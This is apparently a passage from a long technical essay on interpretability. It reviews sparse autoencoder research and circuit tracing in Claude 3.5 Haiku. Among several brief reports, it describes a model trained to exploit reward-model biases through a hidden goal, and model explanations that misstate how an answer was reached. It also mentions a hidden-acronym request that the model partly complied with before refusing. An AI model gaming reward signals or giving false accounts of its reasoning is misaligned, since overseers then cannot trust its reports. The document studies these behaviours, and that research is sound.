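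The best evidence that models have not passed the interpretability peak comes from Claude 3 Sonnet. Steering showed that some of its abstract features affect its behaviour in line with their names, and the ordinary concepts missing from its dictionaries were missing largely because they were rare. If larger dictionaries continued to fill such gaps, the main obstacle for auditors would be expense. But Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4 were much weaker than the frontier models of 2026, so even a complete dictionary for either would not show whether later models have passed the peak.

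Larger models in GPT-4's family needed larger dictionaries, and the features in GPT-4 itself were often unclear. This is at most indirect evidence that frontier models are past the peak, because the difficulty appeared in models that were probably all below or near human level at most tasks. Olah's curve does not predict a steady increase in difficulty across that range, unless individual concepts become clearer but their growing number hides the improvement.

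Those who doubt that a single peak exists can cite the Gemma and Qwen results. In Gemma, the share of features that passed the filter varied more with position in the model than with model size. In Qwen, how well the dictionaries preserved the model's performance depended on the layer, the component and sometimes the dictionary size. But the Gemma comparison stops at 27 billion parameters, and a pattern that is flat among small models could still rise or fall in larger ones.

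In the comments under the forum post *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, one of the GPT-4 paper's authors said that the research relies on current models being simple or modular enough to interpret. The author thought a different kind of AI would likely replace them within about ten years, and that finding its internals too entangled to understand would be a warning that existing safety methods might fail. The 2024 dictionaries do not show that GPT-4 was already this entangled, but they leave too much of the model unexplained to rule it out.

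## Whether unexplained features are alien or products of the tools

Every dictionary that researchers have trained on a language model leaves part of the model unexplained. In the largest Gemma 3 model, for instance, more than three-quarters of a random sample of features had no coherent pattern. Frontier models may already be past the interpretability peak if such features stand for concepts that people lack, but if the features come from the way SAEs work, they are little evidence of whether the models have passed it.

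This remainder includes unlabelled features, which neither a person nor a language model can describe accurately. It also includes dense features, which are active on a large share of tokens, typically more than 10%, so the texts that activate them are often too varied to suggest a label. Another part is reconstruction error, which is whatever the dictionary doesn't reproduce of an activation. An SAE can also split one concept among several features, or one feature can absorb part of another, and the pieces may be hard to recognise even when the concept is ordinary.

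### Features without a label

Researchers usually label a feature by showing a language model the texts that activate it most strongly and asking what they have in common. This works only if the feature's role is visible in those texts. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, point out that a feature may instead have a function inside the model, such as making later positions in the text more likely to attend to an earlier one. That function could be precise without corresponding to any word or topic.

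To find out how many features correspond to words, Liu and Deng used the weights alone to calculate which ten tokens each feature makes most likely. A feature passed if those tokens had similar spellings and similar internal representations, and if its effect was concentrated on a few tokens. One feature that passed promoted "freezer", "ice", "chilled" and "frozen". On average across layers, about 24% of features passed in Gemma 2 2B and 26% in Gemma 2 9B. They set the cutoffs separately for each model, at the median of one of its layers, so the difference isn't evidence that the larger model is more readable.

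The result also depended on the layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, almost no features passed in the early layers, but over half did in the final layer. When Liu and Deng examined the input tokens that switch a feature on, instead of the output tokens it promotes, the early layers did very well and the later ones badly. Someone who used only one of these tests would call many features unreadable that they could explain with the other.

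### Split and absorbed features

Feature splitting occurs when a larger dictionary has several narrow features where a smaller one has a single broad feature. In Claude 3 Sonnet, one San Francisco feature split into eleven. The narrow features may follow distinctions that people seldom make. In Gemma 2 2B, for example, one feature promotes next tokens that begin with "b" and another promotes those that begin with "br".

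Absorption is harder to spot. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai et al., 2026) describes it as a failure in which other features partly capture a concept that its main feature should represent. Training for sparsity encourages it. Suppose a model represents "animal" as (1, 0) and adds (0, 1) when the animal is a cat, so a cat has the activation (1, 1). An SAE with a separate feature for each direction needs two active features for a cat, with a total activation of 2. A single feature along (1, 1) reproduces the same activation at a strength of √2 (about 1.4), so the sparsity penalty is smaller.

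The SAE then has one feature for cats and another that is active on every animal except cats. A person who inspected the second feature would find a category that no language has a word for, even though the model has only the familiar concepts "animal" and "cat".

More training data doesn't reliably reduce absorption. Ghosh and colleagues trained four types of SAE on three language models, and the SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million tokens often showed less absorption than those trained on 500 million.

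### Dense features

SAEs are meant to find sparse features, so a feature that is active on a third of all tokens could be an accident of training. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*. They took an SAE trained on a late layer of Gemma 2 2B, removed the subspace spanned by its dense features from the model's activations, and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE had hardly any dense features. Removing the subspace spanned by an equal number of ordinary features did not have this effect, so the dense features reflect something in the model.

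Many dense features come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. Feature activations in an SAE cannot be negative, so the SAE needs two features to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative. Gao and colleagues had noticed such pairs in GPT-2 small, where the less active member always seemed uninterpretable. They guessed that training had gone wrong and that this member cancelled mistaken activations of the other. The evidence from Gemma suggests a simpler explanation, that many pairs are the two ends of one axis.

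Sun and colleagues also found that some of the features track how far a token is from the start of its sentence, paragraph or text. Others separate words that carry meaning, such as nouns and verbs, from words like "the" and "in". Removing some features from another group, in the late layers, made the model more or less confident in its predictions overall. This group had looked meaningless because its directions have little direct influence on which token comes next, and reading example texts would not have revealed the effect on confidence.

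The most puzzling group of features changed meaning from text to text. One pair distinguished facts about a casino from a search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. The researchers steered the model with such pairs and asked a language model to judge whether the new output matched examples of text where the feature had been active. For the pairs that worked best, the judge found the answer unclear in 2–5% of cases when the examples came from the same text, but in 53–80% when they came from other texts.

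These features may mark whichever topic is current. People can easily understand that role, although no fixed label would describe the features. Sun and colleagues could not rule out that the features have a constant meaning that nobody can interpret. They explained fewer than half of the dense features they found and suspected that some of the rest were noisy mixtures of sparse ones.

### Dark matter in the reconstruction error

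Even if people could label every feature, the labels would not cover the error, which is the part of each activation that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) fails to reconstruct. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied this error in Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They recorded about 247,000 activations and used 150,000 of them to fit a linear map that predicts the error from the original activation. On the remaining activations, the map predicted between 15% and 72% of the variation in the error, depending on the SAE. It would have failed if the error were random noise. Larger SAEs also mostly reconstructed poorly the same tokens as smaller ones.

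The predictable part probably includes features that a larger dictionary would learn. Engels and colleagues called the rest nonlinear error and measured it as

nonlinear share = 1 − R²(x, x̂ + Bx)

Here x is the activation, x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction, B is the fitted map and R² is the variance explained. If a small SAE leaves 30% of the variance unexplained and the map predicts half of that error, the nonlinear share is 15%. If a larger SAE leaves 20% unexplained but the map predicts a quarter of that error, the nonlinear share is still 15%.

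Engels and colleagues found this pattern in the middle layers of both Gemma models. With the number of active features fixed, larger dictionaries reduced the total error but left the nonlinear share roughly constant, though in other layers that share fell slightly. A better procedure for choosing the active features also hardly changed the nonlinear share.

The nonlinear error still affects the model's predictions. When the researchers added either part of the error back to the SAE's reconstruction, predictions improved roughly in proportion to that part's size. They also trained a new SAE on each part. The SAE trained on the nonlinear error left 59% of the variation unexplained, compared with 54% for the other. The features from the nonlinear error also scored about 5 percentage points lower on automated interpretability, which measures how well a language model can predict when a feature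 is active from a written explanation of it.

These differences are small, but together with the constant nonlinear share they make it doubtful that larger dictionaries alone will explain everything. They are weaker evidence for alien concepts, because the error could consist of familiar features that the model combines in a way no sum of directions can express, and some of it depends on the SAE's reconstruction.

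### Concepts on curves and surfaces

An SAE represents each feature as a direction, and only the feature's strength can vary. Models represent some concepts in other shapes. Engels and colleagues cite earlier work that found circular representations in Mistral and Llama models.

Suppose a model places the seven days of the week at equal distances around a circle. An SAE with up to two active features at a time can reconstruct every day perfectly using four directions spaced 90 degrees apart around the circle. Rotating all four by the same angle works equally well, so reconstruction accuracy gives no reason to prefer one set over another. The table shows one feature's activation when its direction points at Monday and when it points halfway between Monday and Tuesday.

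| Day | Direction at Monday | Direction between Monday and Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday | 0.62 | 0.22 |
| Monday | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Tuesday | 0.62 | 0.90 |
| Wednesday | 0 | 0.22 |
| Thursday to Saturday | 0 | 0 |

A person might label one feature "Monday" and be puzzled that it is also active on Sunday and Tuesday. Another feature has no obvious name. Both are arbitrary slices of a circle that is easy to recognise when all seven days are seen together. Surfaces are harder to capture than circles because directions can turn in more ways, so a dictionary needs more of them to cover the whole shape.

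Stretching a space can also change the features an SAE finds. In *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery*, Xiao and Wilson (2026) trained SAEs on two versions of artificial data with known features. Both versions contained the same information, but in one, some directions were up to 100 times longer than others, so an error along the longest counted 10,000 times as much in training as an equal error along the shortest. The average cosine similarity between true and learned features, which is 1 for identical directions, was 0.506 for this version and 0.913 for the unstretched one. The stretched version scored higher when the features originated in the stretched space. Researchers working on a real model don't know which version is right.

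### Features that change with the random seed

Training an SAE starts from random weights set by a number called the seed. If an SAE's features were the concepts a model really uses, training with another seed should produce nearly the same features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that it often doesn't. In SAEs with about 131,000 features, trained on one component of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. They concluded that an SAE is a useful way to break up activations, but not a universal list of the model's features.

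In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at the features that fail to recur. They trained 96 SAEs on the same GPT-2 activations and counted two features as a match if the angle between their directions was at most about 46 degrees. About 52% of features were stable, meaning they had a match in at least 95% of the other SAEs. About 10% were unstable, with a match in at most 5%.

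The unstable features seem unlikely to be important alien concepts. They were active less than half as often as the stable ones, and automatic explanations of them often mentioned word fragments, capital letters or punctuation. To allow for the difference in activity, the researchers removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones. Removing the unstable features still had much less effect on the reconstruction and on GPT-2's predictions.

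Although individual unstable features rarely recurred, the subspaces they span did. A subspace is the set of all points reachable by combining certain directions, such as a plane in ordinary space. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the main directions of one SAE's unstable features described another SAE's unstable features nearly as well as that SAE's own directions did. This would happen if SAEs trained with different seeds divided the same circle into different slices, as in the example of the week.

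A test on artificial data showed that such a choice is enough to cause instability. The researchers created 100 features in a 32-dimensional space and placed 20 of them in a single plane. SAEs found the other 80 with almost every seed, but a given feature in the plane recurred only about a quarter of the time. Gerasimov and colleagues connect this to Bhalla and colleagues' argument that a concept with several dimensions can have many equally valid SAE descriptions.

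The recurrence of subspaces is good evidence that unstable features are not pure noise. But the unstable subspace in GPT-2 had an effective size of about 60% of the full space, and even two arbitrary subspaces of that size would overlap considerably, so the match is impressive mainly for the first few directions. The experiment also doesn't prove that every unstable feature arises this way.

Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) found in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* that features with many close neighbours recurred more often than isolated ones. They had expected isolated features to be the most stable, because a crowded region gives an SAE more directions to choose from. The matched features were active on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, so these were not chance matches between nearby directions. The second-best matches had almost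 no correlation.

Training choices strongly affect how many features recur, as the next table shows. The Gemma rows compare each SAE with one trained on 500 million tokens, while the other rows compare SAEs that differ only in their seed. The matching rules also differ, so the table cannot show whether recurrence changes with the size of the subject model.

| Subject model | SAE | Features that recurred |
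|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 64 active features per token | 64% |
| Pythia-70m | 128 active features per token | 56% |
| Pythia-70m | 256 active features per token | 3% |
| GPT-2 | Fixed number of active features (64) | 52% |
| GPT-2 | Sparsity penalty, about 62 active on average | 81% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Trained on 5 million tokens | 2% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Trained on 50 million tokens | 29% |
| Llama 3 8B | About 131,000 features | 30% |

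Longer training helps only up to a point. In GPT-2, the unstable share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. The SAE with a sparsity penalty was far more stable than the one with a fixed number of active features, but it explained 83% of the variance instead of 89%.

### Random networks and random directions

Recurrence across seeds can also expose features that have convincing labels but reflect nothing the model has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. A language model explained each sampled feature, and the researchers tested whether the explanation helped it recognise the tokens that activated the feature. In many cases, features from the random networks scored about as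 well as those from the trained ones.

The text itself probably causes much of this effect. Most words are rare, so even a random network receives sparse inputs and may preserve some of their structure. An SAE can then find a feature for a single word, which is easy to explain. Heap and colleagues could still tell trained networks from random ones by counting how many different tokens activated each feature. In trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, while in random networks they still responded to only one or a few.

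When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a random copy of GPT-2, automatic explanations again scored well, but the share of stable features fell sharply. The problem was therefore visible in feature stability but not in the explanation scores.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, put the randomness in the SAE instead of the subject model. They trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B while holding some parts at or near their random starting values. One version kept its feature directions fixed, another could move each direction only slightly, and a third kept fixed the weights that determine when each feature is active. They reported these representative scores.

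| Measure | Fully trained SAE | Partly random SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting known concepts with a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one attribute without disturbing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These results make it risky to infer real concepts from good scores. However, some of these SAEs could have learned a good deal despite the limit on how far their directions could move. Each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, which still allows 0.6 of its length to lie along a learned direction.

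Korznikov and colleagues found a more direct failure on artificial data, where they knew the true features. They created 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave each SAE the correct dictionary size and sparsity. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, four types of SAE each explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them found only 7–9% of the true features, nearly all of them common ones, and the fourth found 43%. Most of the features in these dictionaries therefore did not closely match any true feature, even though the data contained no alien concepts.

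### What would mark a truly alien feature

An unlabelled feature is therefore only a candidate alien feature. It should recur across methods as well as seeds, because every SAE is built on the assumption that features are straight directions, and training with a new seed could repeat the same error. Removing or strengthening the feature should also change the model's behaviour consistently, since otherwise it may be a by-product of reconstruction.

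Finally, the feature should remain unexplained after serious effort. That would include studying its effects as well as its example texts, looking for a feature that is its opposite, and checking whether it and its neighbours form a curve. Researchers would also need to consult experts in the relevant subject, because a feature from a model's work in advanced mathematics might baffle an interpretability researcher but be obvious to a mathematician.

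None of the leading candidates from this research meets all three conditions. The dense features that Sun and colleagues could not explain come closest. They belong to a group that reflects real structure in the model, and some of its members have clear causal effects. But nobody has shown that each unexplained feature matters, and one project on a 2-billion-parameter model is not yet enough to rule out a familiar explanation. The nonlinear error persists across dictionary sizes and affects predictions, but researchers have not isolated a testable feature in it. The unstable features in GPT-2 recur only as a group and have little individual effect.

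AlphaZero's chess concepts are better evidence of useful ideas that people lack, but grandmasters could partly learn them. The concepts are also not direct evidence about language models.

### Whether the remainder grows with model size

A growing share of unexplained features would be more informative than the existence of some. The evidence so far doesn't settle whether the share grows. Larger models in GPT-4's family needed larger dictionaries, but they may simply have had more concepts. Automated interpretability scores are also a poor guide. Heap and colleagues found that these scores rose with model size even for networks with random weights, so a higher score in a larger model doesn't necessarily mean its concepts are cleaner.

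Unlabelled features, dense features and reconstruction error all occur in GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B, which are far too weak to have outgrown human concepts in most domains, so finding them in a frontier model would not show that it has passed the peak. The evidence would be much stronger if features that met the three conditions became more common as models overtook people in a particular domain.

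## Whether traced circuits follow reasoning that people can recognise

Even if researchers could label every feature in a model, they might not be able to follow how the features combine to produce an answer, which was one of Filan's objections to the curve. To test this, researchers can trace the steps between a prompt and an answer and ask whether a person can make sense of them. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) does this for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024.

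### From features to an attribution graph

An SAE shows which features are active at one point in a model, but not how the model computes them from earlier ones. The main obstacle is the MLP layers, the blocks of neurons that process each token position separately. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda pointed out in 2024 that a feature usually combines many neurons, each with its own nonlinear response. A circuit built from such features either is unmanageably large or confuses what a layer does on one prompt with what it does in general. They proposed replacing MLP layers with transcoders, whose sparse features predict a layer's output from its input.

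Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. For layer ℓ, the feature activations a and the estimated MLP output ŷ are

a_ℓ = JumpReLU(E_ℓ x_ℓ)

ŷ_ℓ = D_(1→ℓ) a_1 + D_(2→ℓ) a_2 + … + D_(ℓ→ℓ) a_ℓ

Here x_ℓ is the residual stream, E and D are learned matrices, and JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. As with an SAE, training penalises both errors and active features. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features across all layers.

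Swapping the model's MLP layers for the transcoder produces a replacement model. Its errors build up from layer to layer, so the researchers correct it separately for each prompt. They add error nodes, which nobody can interpret, to supply whatever the transcoder missed. They also freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much each token position draws on earlier ones, at their values in the original model. The corrected replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. Each feature's input is then a sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and error nodes.

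An attribution graph maps how much each feature contributes to later ones. A feature's contribution is its activation multiplied by the weight of the connection between the two features. Suppose a feature for Texas has an activation of 4, and its connection to a feature that promotes the word "Austin" has a weight of 0.5. The Texas feature then contributes 2. If a feature for capital cities contributes 3 and an error node contributes 1, the "Austin" feature receives 6 in total, and the one-sixth that comes from the error node is unexplained.

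A full graph can have millions of connections, so the researchers keep only the parts with the most influence on the output. They convert the contributions to shares, which they store in a matrix A, and add up the paths of every length:

B = A + A² + A³ + …

In the example, Texas supplies a third of the input to the "Austin" feature. If the output gets 60% of its input from that feature and 10% directly from Texas, the influence of Texas is 0.6 × ⅓ + 0.1 = 0.3. Pruning by influence typically removes about nine-tenths of the nodes, and the graph then explains about a fifth less of the behaviour. Hundreds of nodes can remain, so the researchers group related features by hand and draw a simpler diagram.

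The graph describes the replacement model, and the original model may work differently, so the researchers suppress or strengthen features in the original and check whether the effects match the graph. Some agreement is automatic because the direct effect of one feature on the next follows from how they build the graph, so the effects on the model's final answer are a better test.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

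Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have memorised a similar sentence or worked out the state first and then the capital.

Lindsey and colleagues found a path that matches the second explanation. Features for Dallas activate features for Texas. Separately, features for the word "capital" activate features that promote the name of a capital city. The Texas features and the features that promote a capital's name together activate features that promote "Austin".

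When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, but the features that promote a capital city hardly changed. The model then named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features that promote a capital, the model gave answers that were not capitals.

The researchers also replaced the Texas features with California features taken from a prompt about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento", although the prompt still mentioned Dallas. This is strong evidence that the model uses the state as an intermediate step. Swapping in places that were not US states sometimes required stronger changes, perhaps because they fit less naturally into this circuit.

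The graph also had direct connections from Dallas to Austin, so the model used an association between the two cities alongside the two-step route through Texas. People may well do the same, and both routes are easy to understand.

### Adding 36 and 59

The same model adds 36 and 59 in a less familiar way. It estimates the sum and computes its last digit in parallel, then combines the two.

| Step | Approximate size | Last digit |
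|---|---|---|
| Features of the numbers | One is near 36 and the other near 60 | One ends in 6 and the other in 9 |
| Features of the pair | Something near 36 plus something near 60 | Ends in 6 plus ends in 9 |
| Features of the sum | Near 92 | Ends in 5 |

The number ending in 5 closest to 92 is 95, the correct answer. The approximate path can be off by a few units without causing a mistake.

Interventions by Ameisen and colleagues largely confirmed that the two paths are separate. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98, as if it were adding two numbers that end in 9. The answer stayed about the same size, but its last digit changed. However, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91, whereas the same logic would predict 92.

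The step in the middle row works like a lookup table, and Ameisen and colleagues trace the need for it to the model's architecture. A feature switches on when the sum of its inputs is high enough. If those inputs come straight from the two numbers, its total input t is one amount for the first number plus another for the second, apart from a constant. Therefore

t(1, 4) + t(2, 3) = t(1, 3) + t(2, 4)

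A feature for "the sum is 5" would need a positive t for both pairs on the left. At least one pair on the right would then also have a positive t, so the feature would also respond to a sum of 4 or 6. The model therefore can't compute a general feature for the sum directly from the numbers in one step. It first needs features for particular combinations, such as a number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9.

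Anyone who knows the single-digit addition table can understand this circuit, but it isn't the method children learn at school. When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it got its answer, it described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. They traced the answer again in this longer exchange and found the same parallel paths. Their explanation is that a model learns to describe arithmetic by imitating human explanations, but develops its method of calculation separately during training. A model's own account can therefore make its computation appear more human than it is.

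Nikankin and colleagues found very similar rules in Llama's arithmetic. Ameisen and colleagues also describe how such rules connect, with simple ones feeding into more exact ones, which makes the collection look less disorderly. The lookup feature for 6 and 9 is also useful well beyond arithmetic problems. It was active on a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, just before the year of publication. Adding the volume number to 1959, the year before the journal began, gives 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with one for adding two numbers that end in 9, the predicted year changed to 1998.

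This reuse is hard to reconcile with the idea that the model has only a separate makeshift rule for each situation. However, the researchers first mislabelled the lookup feature as one for sums ending in 5 because they relied on example texts. They corrected the mistake by plotting the feature's activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, but most subjects have no such complete set of cases to test.

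### Other circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Several of the other circuits resemble human reasoning more closely than the addition circuit does. In one prompt, a woman who is 30 weeks pregnant has abdominal pain, high blood pressure and mildly abnormal liver tests, and the model must suggest one more symptom to ask about. Its features for these symptoms activated features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the prompt never named. The pre-eclampsia features then promoted the answer "visual disturbances", a warning sign of the condition. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model instead suggested decreased appetite, which fits bile system disorders, the other diagnosis represented in the graph.

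In another medical case, the model produced a sensible question about chest pain, but the graph did not show clearly whether the model had compared the likely diagnoses. Lindsey and colleagues say the model often seems to combine many rough rules, some more medically sound than others.

The model also planned its rhymes. After a first line ending in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the second line began. The model then wrote a line ending in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, it wrote a different line ending in "habit". When they inserted a new end word in 25 randomly chosen poems, the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Researchers have since replicated the planning result on Claude Opus 4.6, a much stronger model.

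The researchers asked the model for the cosine of a large number, which it could not calculate, and suggested that the final answer was 4. The next step was to multiply the cosine by 5, so the model worked backwards from 4 and gave the cosine as 0.8. Suppressing the features involved in dividing 4 by 5 moved the answer away from 0.8. People would recognise this as motivated reasoning, although the model's written explanation presented it as an ordinary calculation.

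A circuit for decoding a hidden word resembled human reasoning much less. The prompt hid a dangerous word in the initials of a phrase and asked for instructions. A person would normally put the letters together, recognise the word and then decide whether to help. In the model, separate paths promoted the letters, and their results combined only in the output. Each operation was simple, but the model had no internal representation of the whole word before writing it, so it began to comply and refused only in the next sentence.

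Lindsey and colleagues also traced a model that Anthropic had trained to exploit known biases in reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. One feature represented those biases. It was active in all 100 short dialogues they tried, but in only one of the same texts without the dialogue format. Suppressing this and related features reduced the probability that the model would add an unwanted verse about the poem itself to a poem from about 48% to 12%. However, the model's habit of recommending chocolate in recipes depended mostly on other paths. A readable feature for a hidden goal may therefore explain only part of the behaviour produced by training for that goal.

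### Sharing across languages in a larger and a smaller model

These case studies show what one model does, but the interpretability curve describes how models change as they become stronger. Lindsey and colleagues made one of the few direct comparisons between models by measuring how much Claude 3.5 Haiku and a smaller model reuse features across languages.

The researchers first asked Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Features shared across the languages represented smallness and the idea of an opposite, and language-specific features turned the result into a word. When the researchers replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms taken from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym in each language. This required six times the features' normal activation, so they had probably not found the whole mechanism.

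For the comparison, they used paragraphs on many subjects, along with French and Chinese translations of each. In each layer, they divided the number of features active in both versions of a paragraph by the number active in at least one. If each version activates 300 features and they share 150, the score is 150/450, or one-third. They compared these scores with the overlap between unrelated paragraphs, because some features are active in almost any text.

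Haiku shared more features between languages than the smaller model did, particularly when the languages used different scripts. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that the proportion of shared features was more than twice as high. Sharing was greatest in the middle layers, while the first and last layers mostly handled particular languages.

We would expect this if a larger model replaces separate features for "cheese" and "fromage" with a single concept, as models on the rising slope should. But this is only one comparison between two models, and the difference may also depend on their training data or on how well each model's transcoder captured its features. A feature that many languages share also need not correspond to a human concept, because an alien abstraction could be just as independent of language.

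In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) trained models on different mixtures of languages. They also found that the models use very similar features across languages and then decode them in language-specific ways, so the sharing is unlikely to be peculiar to Claude. Haiku was not entirely neutral between languages, since its shared features had stronger direct links to English words than to their equivalents in other languages.

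Ameisen and colleagues made a smaller comparison of Haiku and an 18-layer research model. Both had similar families of features for addition, but Haiku's were more precise. Haiku answered all the simple sums correctly, while the research model answered 98.6% correctly. The researchers also judged that many of Haiku's features represented richer abstractions. These observations again favour the view that the models are on the rising slope before the interpretability peak.

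However, the transcoders reconstructed Haiku less accurately than the smaller 18-layer model. The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had an average error of 11.5% with 88 active features per token. Haiku's had an error of 21.7% with 235 active features per token, even though it had three times as many features in total. Individual features can therefore become more precise and general while the model as a whole becomes harder to reconstruct.

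### How often tracing works

The traced examples are a biased sample of the model's computation, as Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge. They report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even these successes covered only a small part of the model's mechanisms. The figure is a rough estimate of how often they were satisfied with the result, so it doesn't mean that a quarter of the model is readable.

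Ameisen and colleagues tested more systematically whether the transcoder captures what a model does. When they ran the 18-layer model's replacement without correcting its errors, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's 50% of the time. They used only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, which excluded many easy cases. Even when the tokens matched, the replacement model may have reached its prediction in a different way.

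Adding the errors back makes the output match but leaves gaps in the explanation. In one graph for the 18-layer model, 61% of the influence on the output came from the prompt through features, and the rest came from error nodes. In Haiku, a request with scrambled spelling and capitalisation produced error nodes on almost every important token. The researchers could see that the model refused the request, but not how it recognised that the request was harmful.

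Interventions support the graphs most clearly over short distances. Across 20 prompts, the predicted influence of one feature on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of switching the first feature off. But as the effects of changing features spread through several layers, the replacement model increasingly diverged from the original. A short, well-tested path such as the one from Dallas to Austin is therefore more trustworthy than a long chain supported only by the graph.

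A cross-layer transcoder can also make a computation look simpler than it is. For a prompt that paired Zagreb with Croatia and asked for the match to Copenhagen, a separate transcoder for each layer showed a chain of seven Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version merged them into features in the first layer. This removed repetition but also hid a loop in which features for Copenhagen and Denmark strengthened each other. The original model may contain this loop. Because training penalises active features, one feature that writes to many layers can incur a smaller penalty than a chain of separate ones, whether or not the model works that way.

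Anthropic estimates that reading the graph for a prompt of only tens of words takes a few hours of human effort, and the written reasoning of newer models can run to thousands of words. Even with a high success rate on short prompts, auditors would have far too much to read without better tools or help from other AI systems.

### Computation hidden in attention

Freezing the attention patterns leaves an important part of the computation out of the graph. The graph shows what information attention moves between positions, but not why the model attended to one position rather than another.

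Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt". The model correctly predicts "Sally", and the attribution graph traces this to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show how the model found it. Researchers already knew that in simpler models, certain attention heads find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what came after it. In this case, the graph therefore explains less than the older methods did.

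The gap is more serious for a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph shows that the model answers "B" because of a feature active on option B, but not how the model identified 1945 as the correct year. The researchers found three features that seemed to mark correct answers and confirmed their importance with interventions, but they could only propose how attention used these features.

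Attention may also explain some of the failures on other prompts. In the multilingual example, the graph missed the crucial link between the idea of an opposite and the concept of largeness because that link works through changes in attention. These failures provide little evidence about whether the model's concepts are alien, since the method misses how the model finds a familiar fact such as 1945, just as it would miss how the model finds a strange one.

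The method can also miss the role of inactive features, because its graphs normally include only active ones. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, "can't answer" features are active by default, and features for familiar people or topics suppress them. To explain why the model confidently invents a fact, researchers therefore need to know why its "can't answer" features are inactive. They found this circuit by comparing a question about the basketball player Michael Jordan with one about an unknown name. An inactive feature would be much harder to notice without knowing which two prompts to compare.

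### Counting characters on a curve

Later work on the same model shows that a circuit can look complicated partly because a dictionary has divided it into too many pieces. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts when to start a new line in text with a fixed line width. The model receives tokens instead of an image of the page, so it must track how many characters are on the line.

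If each line holds 50 characters and the current one has 42, the word "aluminum" won't fit because it needs nine more, including the space before it. The attribution graph shows features for the current count and the line width combining to estimate the remaining space. The model then compares this estimate with the length of the word it is likely to write next.

Ten features track the current character count, each active over a range such as 35 to 55 characters. The ranges overlap, so the features' combined activity gives a more exact count. Gurnee and colleagues found that these features trace out a single twisting curve. They averaged the model's activations at each count from 1 to 150, and six dimensions captured 95% of the variation between these averages. When they changed the count within this six-dimensional space, the model broke the line in a different place.

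Attention heads compare the count with the line width by rotating one curve until it lines up with the other. In a simplified example, a clock face has 60 marks, with one hand pointing to the count, 42, and the other to the line width, 50. An attention head that moves the first hand forward eight marks lines it up with the second, so their cosine similarity is 1. If the count is 27, the first hand moves to 35, which is 15 marks, or 90 degrees, from the second hand, and the similarity is 0. This head therefore responds when about eight characters remain. The model uses several heads with different offsets to estimate the remaining space more precisely.

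People usually judge by eye whether a word will fit, so the model's method is unfamiliar, but the quantities it uses are ordinary. A geometric description of the computation is also shorter than one that lists the many interactions among separate features. Gurnee and colleagues call the extra work of interpreting those features one by one a "complexity tax". The geometric method reduces that work when researchers know which quantity to look for, but it would be hard to use for a concept that nobody can easily measure.

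The features were still essential to the discovery. The researchers had first tried probes and interventions without a graph and made little progress, because they were looking for quantities that the model does not represent cleanly. This supports Nanda's view that dictionaries are useful for suggesting explanations people have not thought of.

Gurnee and colleagues also suspect that this circuit is so clear because the model is very good at the task, which is common in its training text and which even tiny models can learn. If they are right, how easy a circuit is to read may depend more on the model's experience with the task than on the model's overall strength.

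### Tracing in open models

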